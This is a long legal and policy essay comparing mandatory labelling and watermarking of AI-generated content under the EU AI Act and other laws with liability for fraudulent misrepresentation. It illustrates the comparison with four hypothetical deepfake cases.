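# Mandatory disclosure of AI-generated content versus liability for fraudulent misrepresentation

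## Two ways to deal with deceptive AI-generated content

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has produced or substantially altered. Most of it deceives nobody, but some does, and deepfakes are a particular worry. These are realistic images, recordings or videos, made or altered with AI, that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In early 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong sent $25 million to criminals who had used AI to impersonate the company's chief financial officer on a video call. *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball 2024), a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes that theft, as well as cloned voices in election campaigns and fake sexual images of real people.

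Governments can require the people who make or publish AI content to disclose that it is AI-generated, or they can leave the content unregulated but punish those who use it to deceive and make them compensate their victims. Lawyers call a disclosure duty an ex ante rule, because it binds people before any harm occurs, and liability for fraud an ex post rule, because its consequences follow the harm. American state legislators introduced more than 300 deepfake bills in their 2024 sessions, and by Ball's account virtually all those that had become law by that October were ex post. The European Union has instead adopted broad disclosure duties, which began to apply in August 2026.

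### Four cases

Deception with AI takes many forms, and a rule that looks excellent against one can look useless against another. Four hypothetical cases cover most of these forms.

- Case A, the cloned executive. A clerk in a company's finance department joins a video call. The chief financial officer, to all appearances, is on the screen and orders an urgent payment to a new supplier. The face and voice are synthetic, and the money goes to a thief abroad.
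- Case B, the celebrity endorsement. An advertisement on a social network shows a famous actor recommending an investment fund. The actor never recommended it and the fund does not exist. Several hundred people send money.
- Case C, the satirical video. A comedian publishes an AI video in which a candidate for office cheerfully confesses to things the real candidate never said. Most viewers laugh. Some, who come across the clip after strangers have reposted it without its title, believe it.
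- Case D, the hotel room. A hotel's website shows an AI picture of a large room with a sea view. The hotel has no such room. A guest books it, pays and arrives.

### What each rule requires, and of whom

A disclosure duty usually falls on both the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it to make or publish content. In the hotel case, an AI company is the provider and the hotel is the deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the EU's AI Act requires the provider to build a machine-readable mark into the system's output, and a deployer who publishes a deepfake to label it.

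A label is a notice that people can see or hear. A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can detect. The two main kinds of mark are watermarks, which are hidden statistical or visual patterns in the content itself, and provenance metadata, which is a record attached to the file, often cryptographically signed, of how it was made and edited. Viewers need a detector to read a mark, so the Commission does not let deployers count the provider's mark as their label.

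The mark must be added when the system generates the content, and the label must be present when a person first sees or hears it. To enforce either duty, an authority must show that the content came from AI, that the duty covered it, and that the mark or label was missing. It does not have to show that there was a victim or any bad intent. The Commission treats whether something is a deepfake as an objective question, so a deployer who never meant to mislead anybody may still have to label it.

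A disclosure rule is ex ante because it can be broken before anyone has lost anything, even though the fine comes afterwards. A hotel that leaves a required label off an AI-generated picture has broken the rule even if no guest ever opens the page. The legal economist Steven Shavell similarly observes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) that authorities ordinarily assess compliance with regulation independently of whether harm occurs.

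Liability for fraudulent misrepresentation is far older than mandatory disclosure of AI-generated content. Its definition doesn't mention AI, so the law treats a cloned voice the same way as a forged letter. The rule applies to everyone, not only AI companies and their customers, and requires nothing in advance except not lying. But the victim has to bring the case and prove it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation* (2024), a model jury instruction, the victim must prove that the speaker made a false statement, knew it was false or made it recklessly, and intended the victim to rely on it, and that the victim reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Relying on a statement means acting, or refraining from acting, because of it, so a lie that didn't affect what the victim did gives them no claim.

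The standard of proof depends on the place and the kind of claim. The UNC School of Government's *N.C.P.I.–Civil 800.00 Fraud* (2018), the pattern instruction for North Carolina, requires the greater weight of the evidence, roughly "more likely than not". A pattern instruction from Illinois Courts requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, from someone who says that fraud led them into a contract. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges over many of the same lies, in which case the state has the burden of proof.

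Deceivers usually reach their victims through an intermediary, such as a platform, a telephone carrier or a bank. In their basic form, neither rule covers these intermediaries. According to the Commission, online platforms and broadcasters that merely pass on other people's content are not deployers. It encourages them to preserve marks and labels, and points out that other EU law puts separate duties on very large platforms. A fraud claim is brought against the person who made the false statement. This gap is a problem because, in the cases of the cloned executive and the celebrity endorsement, the intermediary may be the only party the victim can find.

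The two rules are connected, since a mark disclosing that content is AI-generated can also serve as evidence. In *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, Villegas Bravo (2024) sees two modest purposes in disclosure. A notice to viewers puts them on guard, and a signal embedded in the file can help someone defamed by a fake video, for example, show a judge that AI made it.

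### What a disclosure can reveal

People use the word "disclosure" for revealing at least four different facts. One is that an AI system produced a piece of content, which a label on the hotel's picture would show. Another is that the other party in a conversation is a machine. A notice at the top of a customer service chat discloses this, and it applies to the conversation rather than to any particular file.

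Neither fact identifies the speaker, but some laws address identity directly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor. The Commission also expects AI agents, programs that book, buy and negotiate for someone, to disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. Provenance metadata can include the creator's name too, though Ball notes that C2PA, the best-known standard for it, lets creators keep any part of the record private.

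Disclosure can also cover what the speaker wants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether revealing this has a different effect from revealing only that the speaker is a machine. British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was instructed to change their minds without revealing that goal. One group saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. Another saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for. Only the fuller notice weakened the chatbot's influence, so a law that only requires AI-generated content to be labeled may do little to limit this kind of persuasion.

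The people in the four cases need different facts. The clerk needs to know who is on the call. The investors need to know who paid for the advertisement and why. Viewers of the satirical video need to know that the candidate did not say those words, and a label would be enough to tell them. The hotel guest needs to know whether the room exists, which none of the four facts establishes.

### Origin and truth

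Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that policy debates keep conflating synthetic content with false content, although the use of AI does not determine whether a work is accurate or what its maker intended. A hotel could publish an AI-generated picture that accurately shows one of its rooms, or pass off an ordinary photograph of another hotel's suite as its own. An "AI-generated" label would appear on the accurate picture but not on the deceptive photograph.

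The false photograph is a realistic example. Ball looked back at the summer of 2024, when President Biden left the American presidential race and a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and judged that most of the misinformation in circulation was of much older kinds: people lying, jumping to conspiracy theories, or sharing real material out of context.

In defining deepfakes, the Commission also distinguishes authenticity (whether content is what it purports to be in its source or the way it was made) from truthfulness (whether what it represents is correct). One of its examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. Even if the results are correct, the video needs a label because the executive was never filmed giving the message.

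Lawmakers could instead require labels on false content. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) distinguish process-based labels, which explain how content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it could mislead. Harm-based labels address people's worries more directly, but someone has to judge each item before labeling it, which a rule about origin avoids. Readers do seem to recognize the difference between the two kinds of label from their wording. Rand, Epstein and colleagues found, in research described by MIT Sloan, that people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China associated "AI generated" with content made using AI, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

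The origin of content can still matter to deception, and how much it matters depends on what the lie is about. On the video call, the lie is about origin. The fraud consists entirely of the claim that the chief financial officer is speaking, so a clerk who learned that the face was synthetic would stop at once. Learning that the celebrity endorsement was synthetic would expose the lie about the actor's support but not the lie about the fund. In the hotel room example, learning the origin would expose almost nothing.

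### The cases under both rules

In the case of the cloned executive, a thief who makes a living this way is apparently a deployer under the Commission's definitions and owes the clerk a label, but will not supply one. The provider's mark is more likely to help, since the clerk might get a warning if the thief's software marks the video and the company's meeting software checks for the mark. Fraud law fits the facts almost perfectly. The claim may succeed even if the clerk didn't call back to check. The UNC School of Government's notes record a general rule in North Carolina that relying on a statement without investigating it independently is unreasonable, with an exception where the deceiver used a trick designed to keep the victim from investigating. A cloned superior in a hurry looks very much like such a trick. But the thief is hard to find and may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable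 to pay what a court awards or beyond the court's reach.

In the case of the fake celebrity endorsement, a disclosure duty can in principle apply across borders. Under the Commission's reading, a company outside the EU that uses a celebrity deepfake in an advertisement shown in the EU is a deployer. Honest firms that use a synthetic face with the celebrity's permission would owe the same label, so the label cannot distinguish their advertisements from the fraudulent one. Under fraud law, each investor has a claim but probably does not know the name of the person to sue. The celebrity has no fraud claim because they did not rely on the advertisement, and must turn to other law, such as rights over their own image.

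How the EU's labelling duty applies to the satirical video depends on who made it and how obvious the joke is. The duty exempts a private person who posts a deepfake on social media in a purely personal capacity, but covers a comedian who regularly earns money this way. If the satire is evident, the comedian may disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission does not expect deployers to plan for viewers outside the foreseeable audience who see the clip through third parties, yet those are the viewers it misleads. Fraud law barely applies, because the comedian did not intend anyone to act on the confession as fact, and a voter who believed it has suffered no loss that a court would ordinarily compensate. This could be seen as a gap in the law or as sensible protection for jokes about politicians.

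The hotel is the easiest of the four to sue because it has an address and assets. The Commission lists AI pictures that mislead customers about a product's actual appearance as deepfakes, so the hotel must label the picture. If it left the whole matter to an advertising agency that decided for itself to use AI, the agency must label it instead. The label would not make a misleading advertisement lawful. The guest has a sound fraud claim if the hotel knew it had no such room or did not care whether it did, but few people will sue over the price of three nights.

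### What the choice depends on

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four general considerations for choosing between these two kinds of rules: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it in full, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about accidents, so the analysis fits deliberate deception imperfectly. But the second consideration plainly applies to the thief abroad, and the third to the guest with a small loss.

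Disclosure can only work if deceptive content carries a mark or label, and it may not, because the people who would have to reveal its origin have the most reason to hide it. Much then depends on whether people who see a label believe the content less or act differently, and whether they come to trust unlabelled content more than they should. Whether liability works depends on whether victims or prosecutors can identify the deceiver, whether there is money to recover, and whether the prospect of a judgment discourages somebody who expects never to face one.

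Free speech law limits both approaches, especially for satire. It raises the questions of how far a state may require speakers to disclose their use of AI, and how far it may punish falsehoods that cause no financial loss. Another problem is that a fake of an actor or a political candidate can harm that person, who was never deceived by it and never acted on it. A further question arises when a thief uses a cloned voice on an unlabeled call to trick a clerk into sending money, and the clerk's employer cannot reach the thief. Should the bank that sent the money, or the company that supplied the cloning tool, bear part of the loss?

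## The case for mandatory disclosure, and what the laws require

The European Commission justifies the disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act as a way to prevent harm, including impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale. It also cites respect for the people who see and hear AI content, who cannot make informed decisions about it without knowing what it is. American supporters of disclosure make both arguments. Other arguments are practical and concern who can best reveal where content came from.

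### The arguments for disclosure

Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, describes the idea behind the European law as a right to know when a machine made content that could pass for real. Fraud law protects no such right. Someone who confides for months in a chatbot they believe is a person may lose no money and even get good advice. That person has no fraud claim, but many people would still call the pretence wrong. The argument for this right also doesn't depend on labels changing anyone's behaviour.

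The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more alarming version of the argument in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in The Atlantic. He compared AI systems that pass for people to counterfeit money, which societies have always punished harshly because it undermines the trust they depend on. He wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on. He proposed a watermark modeled on the pattern that helps copying machines recognize most banknotes. Phones and computers would look for the watermark and interrupt a fake with a warning.

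The comparison with forged banknotes, which always misrepresent their origin, suits fake people better than AI content in general. An AI picture of a real hotel room, for example, need not misrepresent anything. Dennett's remedy would also require phones and computers to check for marks, which none of the laws below does.

Sponsors of American bills put more weight on harm that money cannot undo. Representative Valerie Foushee's *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, opens with a list of examples that includes a fake Tom Hanks endorsing a dental plan, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that caused a brief dip in the stock market, and robocalls in a cloned voice of President Biden that gave New Hampshire voters false information to discourage them from voting in a primary. Somebody who paid for the dental plan could in theory get the money back.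 But no court can give a voter back a missed primary, and an investor who sold during the dip would struggle to find anyone to sue. A warning at the time would have helped these people more than a judgment years later.

The same bill cites a 2022 study in which people told deepfake images from real ones with only 62 percent accuracy and were highly confident whether or not they were right. Image generators have improved greatly since then, so looking carefully is a poor substitute for disclosure.

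The company that runs an AI system can also supply this information most easily, because it can record the origin of its output automatically. Anyone who sees the content later has to guess. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) had experienced researchers examine 500 social media posts by hand. The study counted all synthetic content, partly because it is becoming impossible to tell by eye whether generative AI or another advanced technique produced it.

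In his analysis of accidents, Shavell argues that private parties knowing more about a risk than the authorities do is a reason to favour liability. The authorities' lack of knowledge is less of a problem for disclosure rules, because they don't need to know how dangerous any particular picture is. They only need to make the company that knows the picture's origin disclose it.

Another argument for mandatory disclosure is that authorities can act even when each victim's loss is too small to sue over. Suppose the hotel in the fourth case misleads two thousand guests, at a cost of €100 each. Perhaps none of them would go to court. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authority, which can also act on its own initiative, and nobody has to prove a loss. The weakness is that a fine punishes the hotel without repaying the guests.

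Marks are also useful to people other than the viewer, and the Commission expects them to help journalists, researchers, regulators and platforms. A platform that scans uploads for marks could label thousands of fakes that no individual viewer would have checked. Villegas Bravo hopes that marks will also help identify culprits, for example by letting a copyright holder trace a file's provenance to its creator. European marks will show that content came from AI but will not directly identify who asked for it, because the Commission takes the view that, under data protection law, providers should not process information about the creator for marking.

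Villegas Bravo supports disclosure but expects little from it. A label does not correct false content, and people scrolling through social media will not investigate every picture. She wants lawmakers to require both visible labels and embedded marks, and she wants labels to identify which part of the content is synthetic. Otherwise, a supermarket advertisement with an AI-generated jingle would carry the same notice as one in which all the shoppers are deepfakes.

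Some critics object that labels on political advertisements reduce trust in the candidates who run them. Villegas Bravo replies that labels are supposed to do this, because the manipulation is what reduces trust and the label only reveals it. That is convincing when the AI-made part is the misleading part. But if a candidate used AI to make the background music for an accurate advertisement, a label that made voters believe the advertisement less would leave them worse informed.

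Fakes also help people deny real evidence. A politician, for example, can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Villegas Bravo thinks trustworthy provenance records could reduce it by showing where a recording came from. She also warns that patchy disclosure rules could increase it for a while, because the public would not know what to believe about content without a label.

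### Chatbot notices and machine-readable marks

Article 50 contains four sets of duties. Three concern chatbots, machine-readable marks and visible labels. The other covers systems that infer people's emotions or sort people by their biometric data, and has little to do with deceptive content. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2026 explain all four, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

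Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and AI companions, and the system must also disclose that it is AI when somebody asks.

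No notice is necessary if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, allowing it for a coding tool that only professional developers use but not for a helpdesk chatbot. Police systems legally authorized to investigate crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report offences. The duty does not apply to a human employee who drafts replies with the help of AI, because the customer is dealing with a person.

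The marking duty covers synthetic text, images, audio and video. Providers must mark their output and make sure that people who come across it have some way to detect the mark, so a watermark that only its maker can read would break the rule. The marks and detectors must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible. Robustness includes resisting deliberate attacks as well as ordinary alterations, and interoperability means that different companies' marks and detectors work together. A technique's cost can count against requiring it, but a small company cannot call a technique infeasible just because its own resources are limited.

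Providers need not mark the output of standard editing, such as correcting spelling, translating a text, cropping a photograph or removing red-eye. They must mark a summary, a replaced face, or a photograph whose meaning changes because AI has removed a person. The Commission also excludes source code, very short outputs and messages that only machines will read.

Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems but exempts open-source components. Someone who publishes a model without turning it into a usable system does not have to mark its output, though the Commission encourages them to build marking into the model anyway.

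### Deepfakes and text on matters of public interest

Under the AI Act, deployers must visibly or audibly label deepfakes. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video, and the Commission divides it into four conditions, all of which the content must meet.

1. It must resemble its subject. A high degree of similarity is enough, and the two need not be identical.
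2. The subject must be "existing". The Commission includes anything that could plausibly exist or have existed.
3. The subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. "Entity" here means an animal or other non-human living thing.
4. The content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The second part gives the word "existing" a very broad meaning. A photorealistic portrait of a person who never existed counts as a deepfake, although a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. There are good reasons for this, since an invented doctor can sell a useless medicine as well as a real doctor can. But Rijsbosch and colleagues note that legal scholars disagreed about how far the definition reached before the guidelines, and a court could still read it more narrowly. A narrower reading could exclude the hotel picture, because the room in it does not exist.

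The fourth part depends on context. Cinema audiences expect special effects, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors is not a deepfake, but a digital replica of a dead actor is. The test also covers everyone who might foreseeably see the content. For chatbots, the Commission asks what would be obvious to an average member of the audience, but content may meet the test for deepfakes if it would fool children or elderly people who are likely to come across it.

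The lighter form of disclosure for evident satire also applies to art and fiction, although the Commission is strict about what counts as evident. A work that is both informative and creative needs the ordinary label. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) points out that every advertising example in the guidelines requires the ordinary label, so this exception is unlikely to help advertisers much.

The rule for text is much narrower. Deployers must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or the finances of a listed company. Even then, they can leave off the label if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must check the facts, not just the grammar. Because the exception doesn't depend on how the text was made, the law in effect accepts accountability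 as a substitute for disclosure.

### Fines, dates and the Code of Practice

A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a hotel with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on their provider's own general-purpose models.

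Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, and that period has now ended. Reed Smith lists a further deadline of 2 February 2027 for providers to have an interoperable way to detect watermarks.

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Its two sections cover marking by providers and labelling by deployers. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate.

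Authorities will focus on whether companies that sign the code follow it, and may reduce fines for those that do, but signing does not prove that a company obeys the law. Companies that do not sign have to show that their own methods are good enough, and the guidelines suggest that they compare these methods with the code point by point.

By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). The 103 that signed the providers' section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI (which makes the Grok chatbot), the image generator Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs are not on the list and would have to satisfy Article 50 in some other way. The deployers' section has 219 signatories, among them Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, three organisations that already seemed unlikely to publish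 a fake celebrity endorsement.

### Who owes what in the four cases

In the case of the cloned executive, the company behind the thief's software cannot omit the mark just because the call is live. The Commission lets providers omit marks from unrecorded live content only if marking is not feasible and the people exposed know that the content is synthetic, which the clerk does not. The clerk would have even less protection if the thief downloaded open-source models and assembled a system at home, because the people who published the models have no disclosure duty. The thief would then arguably be both provider and deployer, and so the only person with any duty to warn the clerk. The chatbot rule would apply if an AI agent ran the whole call, but probably not if the thief spoke through a synthetic face, since a human would be in the conversation.

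The social network that was paid to show the celebrity endorsement does not have to label it under Article 50, but it may have duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to society. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the act lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do this, and official guidance treats it as an expectation, but the act does not directly require it. The Digital Services Act covers fakes made with any technique, so it would still apply if the swindler had used ordinary editing software, while the AI Act would not. The actor, who has no fraud claim, can at least complain to the authority about a missing label.

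The comedian's duty to disclose that the satirical video is AI-generated does not pass to the strangers who repost it without its title, because they did not decide how to use the AI. Article 50 therefore places no duty on them, even though they made the video deceptive. The provider's mark may still be in the file, because providers must mark content even when a private person makes it for fun, but whether it stays there depends partly on the platform.

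The hotel must label its picture if AI invented the room or added the sea view, but not if AI only brightened the colours. An AI-written description promising the same view would disappoint the guest just as much, but it would need no label, because ordinary advertising copy does not count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. The picture would also need no label if the hotel had generated it in July 2026, because the duty does not apply to deepfakes made before 2 August.

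### Other countries and American states

Other governments have divided the work differently, especially the job of attaching the visible label.

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content impose duties on AI companies, users and platforms. Companies that generate content must put a visible or audible label on anything that might mislead the public, and a hidden label in the metadata. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and tell viewers if they find it. If a platform has only the user's declaration, it labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If it has only other traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. A user can ask the AI company for a copy without the visible label, but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the company must keep a record of the request for at least six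 months. That record could help investigators find someone who used the content to deceive, which a European mark alone would not do. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels.

India regulates AI-generated content through its rules for internet intermediaries, which the government amended in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio, images or video must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social networks with more than five million users in India must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answers by technical means, and label the synthetic content they find. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal immunity for what its users post, so a missing label can expose it to liability for the deception itself.

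South Korea's AI Basic Act puts the duty on businesses that offer AI products and services. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, label its output, and make the label especially clear when sounds, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality. Artistic works can carry a less intrusive notice, as in Europe. People who use an AI service to make something don't have to label it, so the hotel in the fourth case would probably be exempt.

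California's AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video, but not text, from AI systems with more than a million monthly users. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026), providers must embed a hidden disclosure that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool, whose results cannot include users' personal data. An investigator could still ask a court to make the company reveal the account behind the identifier.

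California only requires providers to give users the option of adding a visible label. A swindler will decline, so the law's protection against fraud depends almost entirely on the hidden mark and on somebody checking for it. Lawmakers seem to have recognized this. The amendment that delayed the act from January to August 2026 also added duties for large online platforms, according to the law firm Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). From January 2027, these platforms must look for provenance data in the content they carry and may not knowingly remove it. Sites that host AI systems may not offer systems that don't comply. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must ensure that their devices embed provenance data by default, which could help people prove that a recording is genuine.

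Utah and Washington have passed similar provenance laws. Bloomberg Law counts 26 states that restrict AI imitations of political candidates, including through disclosure requirements. These restrictions are the American rules most likely to affect the satirical video.

New York's rule is much narrower. Anyone who produces a commercial advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose this. The law defines a synthetic performer as one that looks human but is not recognizable as any real performer. It therefore does not require a notice for the fake celebrity who persuades several hundred people to invest, and the celebrity being imitated has to rely on other laws.

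| Law | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | None of their own; authorities use other laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
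| India's amended intermediary rules | 20 February 2026 | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts |
| New York's synthetic performer law | 9 June 2026 | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for later ones |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026; 1 January 2027 for platforms | $5,000 per violation per day |

### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no national equivalent. In June 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that neither chamber of Congress had considered any bill to regulate AI-generated images outside the context of sexual abuse. Two bills introduced that year show what a national rule might look like.

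U.S. Senator Brian Schatz's proposed *AI Labeling Act of 2026* would require AI providers to embed a clear label and a machine-readable disclosure in every realistic image, video or recording whose meaning the AI had materially affected. A thief who used a mainstream tool to imitate the chief financial officer would have to remove the label before making the call. Platforms with at least 10 million monthly American users, or more than $1.5 billion in revenue, would have to identify marked content to viewers and keep the marks intact. The bill has no exemption for satire, although the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that would enforce these duties, could create exceptions.

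The bill also borrows from fraud law. It would prohibit people from knowingly attaching false disclosures in order to deceive, knowingly distributing unlabelled AI content for financial gain, and selling tools designed to strip labels. It would also prohibit profiting from a genuine recording by falsely labelling it as AI-generated, which is one way to exploit the liar's dividend. Courts could award up to $25,000 per violation, and three times as much against repeat offenders. But only governments, AI providers and platforms could sue under the bill, so the investors who lost money to the celebrity endorsement would still need an ordinary fraud claim.

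Foushee's House bill relies more on platforms. Providers would have to add a machine-readable mark, which could be invisible, and platforms would have to show users the information in it. The Federal Trade Commission would have two years to write the regulations, and the duties would begin 90 days after they took effect. Even if Congress had passed the bill as soon as it appeared in April 2026, companies might not have had to comply until the middle of 2028.

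The two bills define platforms differently, which could matter to the clerk on the video call. Schatz's definition covers services mainly for sharing or searching for content, which probably leaves out meeting software. Foushee's covers any website or application available in the United States with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or 25 million monthly users for three months of the past year. A large video-meeting service could qualify, and would then have to warn the clerk if the thief's video carried a mark.

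## The case for relying on liability for fraudulent misrepresentation

Supporters of liability first object that a labelling duty applies to everyone who publishes realistic AI content, most of whom are not deceiving anybody. They would pursue a thief who deceives someone on a video call and leave alone a hotel that publishes an accurate AI-generated picture, regardless of the software either used.

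### The arguments for liability

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, writes in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), "Fraud is still fraud, whether you use a pen or a keyboard." It reasons that the law holds the person responsible, not the instrument. Laws against fraud, forgery and defamation predate AI-generated video and still apply to it. FIRE wants legislators to enforce these laws first and write new ones only where a real gap exists.

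In a study for the Mercatus Center, Ball proposes punishing people who provably distribute deepfakes with malicious intent, but not making it a crime to create one, since that could catch far too many people. He argues that after-the-fact laws are easier to enforce because they start from a harm that someone can demonstrate in court. They also cannot require companies to do something that is not yet technically possible. He illustrates that risk with AB 3211, a California bill that failed in 2024, which called for watermarks that were "difficult to remove" without defining the phrase. It would also have required AI developers of any size to supply a detection tool, test their watermarks by attacking them, and send the state the results. The bill would have covered some open-source projects maintained by individual graduate students.

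The claim about enforcement is only partly right. Harm is easy to show in a fraud case, but it is often harder to identify the culprit and prove intent. An authority enforcing a labelling duty does not have to prove intent. The point about burdens is stronger against AB 3211 than against California's AI Transparency Act, which exempts smaller systems.

Lisinska and Castro's 2024 report for the Center for Data Innovation, *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, focuses on the mismatch between labels and the problems they are meant to solve. The center is part of ITIF, an American technology think tank. A reader may dismiss a careful, accurate report because it is labeled "AI-generated" and trust a slanted article that a person wrote. Swindlers can also manage without AI, and most apparently did in 2023. Ball cites figures from the security company Keepnet Labs that put deepfakes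 at 2.6 percent of online fraud incidents that year, up from 0.2 percent the year before. The share has very likely grown since, but a rule about deepfakes would not have applied to 97 percent of the incidents in 2023, while fraud law covered all of them.

Lisinska and Castro also argue that removing a warning from harmful content can put people at risk, while removing a label from harmless content does little damage. They conclude that governments should encourage voluntary labels that identify trustworthy content, whether a person or an AI made it, and stop trying to attach permanent warnings to harmful content.

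FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that compulsory labels could help swindlers. Honest users would label their work and look suspicious, while dishonest users would evade the rule and gain credibility because the public would assume that anything without a label was real. The argument depends on whether people do reason this way, which experiments would need to test.

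Some of these supporters would add specific duties to liability. Ball would make the largest social media platforms remove malicious fakes at the victim's request, within perhaps ten business days. He would also require anyone who files a document with the state under penalty of perjury to declare any synthetic content in it, which is a narrow disclosure duty. Lisinska and Castro would make political campaigns disclose materially deceptive media that they knowingly distribute, whatever tool produced it. All the supporters reject a general duty to mark or label content just because AI generated it. FIRE also objects to compelled speech on constitutional grounds.

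### What a victim has to prove

Fraudulent misrepresentation is a tort, a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Most Americans call it that or fraud, while English lawyers call it deceit. American courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not binding, but it is influential, and the US Supreme Court cited the current volume's sections on fraud in June 2024 (Wooster, 2024). The Restatement and the English cases agree on most of the elements of the tort.

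Fraudulent misrepresentation requires a false statement of fact, which can be made without words. In *R v Barnard*, an English criminal case of 1837, a man who did not belong to Oxford University wore a student's cap and gown to get goods on credit. The judge thought the costume alone would have been strong evidence of a false pretence. A synthetic face on a video call misrepresents identity in the same way, but more convincingly. A lie about one's own intentions also counts. In 1885, an English court held company directors liable for raising money for expansion when they meant to spend it on old debts. The swindler behind the celebrity endorsement therefore lies twice, once about the actor and once about what will happen to the investors' money. Vague praise does not count, and the fact must matter. Under *Misrepresentation* (2021), the model jury instruction in Massachusetts, jurors consider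 whether the fact was important to the victim's decision.

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the leading English case, the House of Lords held that a speaker commits fraud by making a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or without caring whether it is true. Carelessness alone is not enough. A tramway company's prospectus had said that the company had the right to use steam power, but it needed official consent, which it later failed to get. The directors were not liable because they had honestly believed what they wrote. The Restatement also covers speakers who know that they lack the confidence or the evidence they claim to have.

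The speaker must intend someone to act on the misrepresentation, but need not have a particular victim in mind. An advertisement addressed to anyone with savings is aimed at everyone who answers it. But someone who makes a fake for one audience is not normally liable to a stranger who later comes across it and acts on it in a way the maker had no reason to expect.

The victim must have relied on the statement, meaning that it influenced what they did. American and English law treat this requirement differently. The Restatement requires "justifiable" reliance, a lenient test that takes into account the particular victim's characteristics. Victims may trust a statement that they could have checked, but not one that they know to be false or that is obviously false to them. Many American courts now require "reasonable" reliance, which compares the victim's conduct with that of a reasonable person.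 *A Wrong Turn* (2018), a law review article, traces the change to the middle of the twentieth century and argues that no other common law country has made it. Under this stricter test, a fraudster can escape liability by persuading the court that a reasonable person would not have been deceived. English courts reject that kind of defence. The House of Lords held in 2002 that a fraudster cannot even reduce the damages by pointing to the victim's carelessness.

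That difference may matter more as AI improves. It is reasonable to be fooled by a perfect clone, but sending money without calling back looks less reasonable as news coverage of clones grows. Disclosure laws could add to the problem, because if every meeting program could check for a provider's mark, a defendant might argue that a sensible company would have checked.

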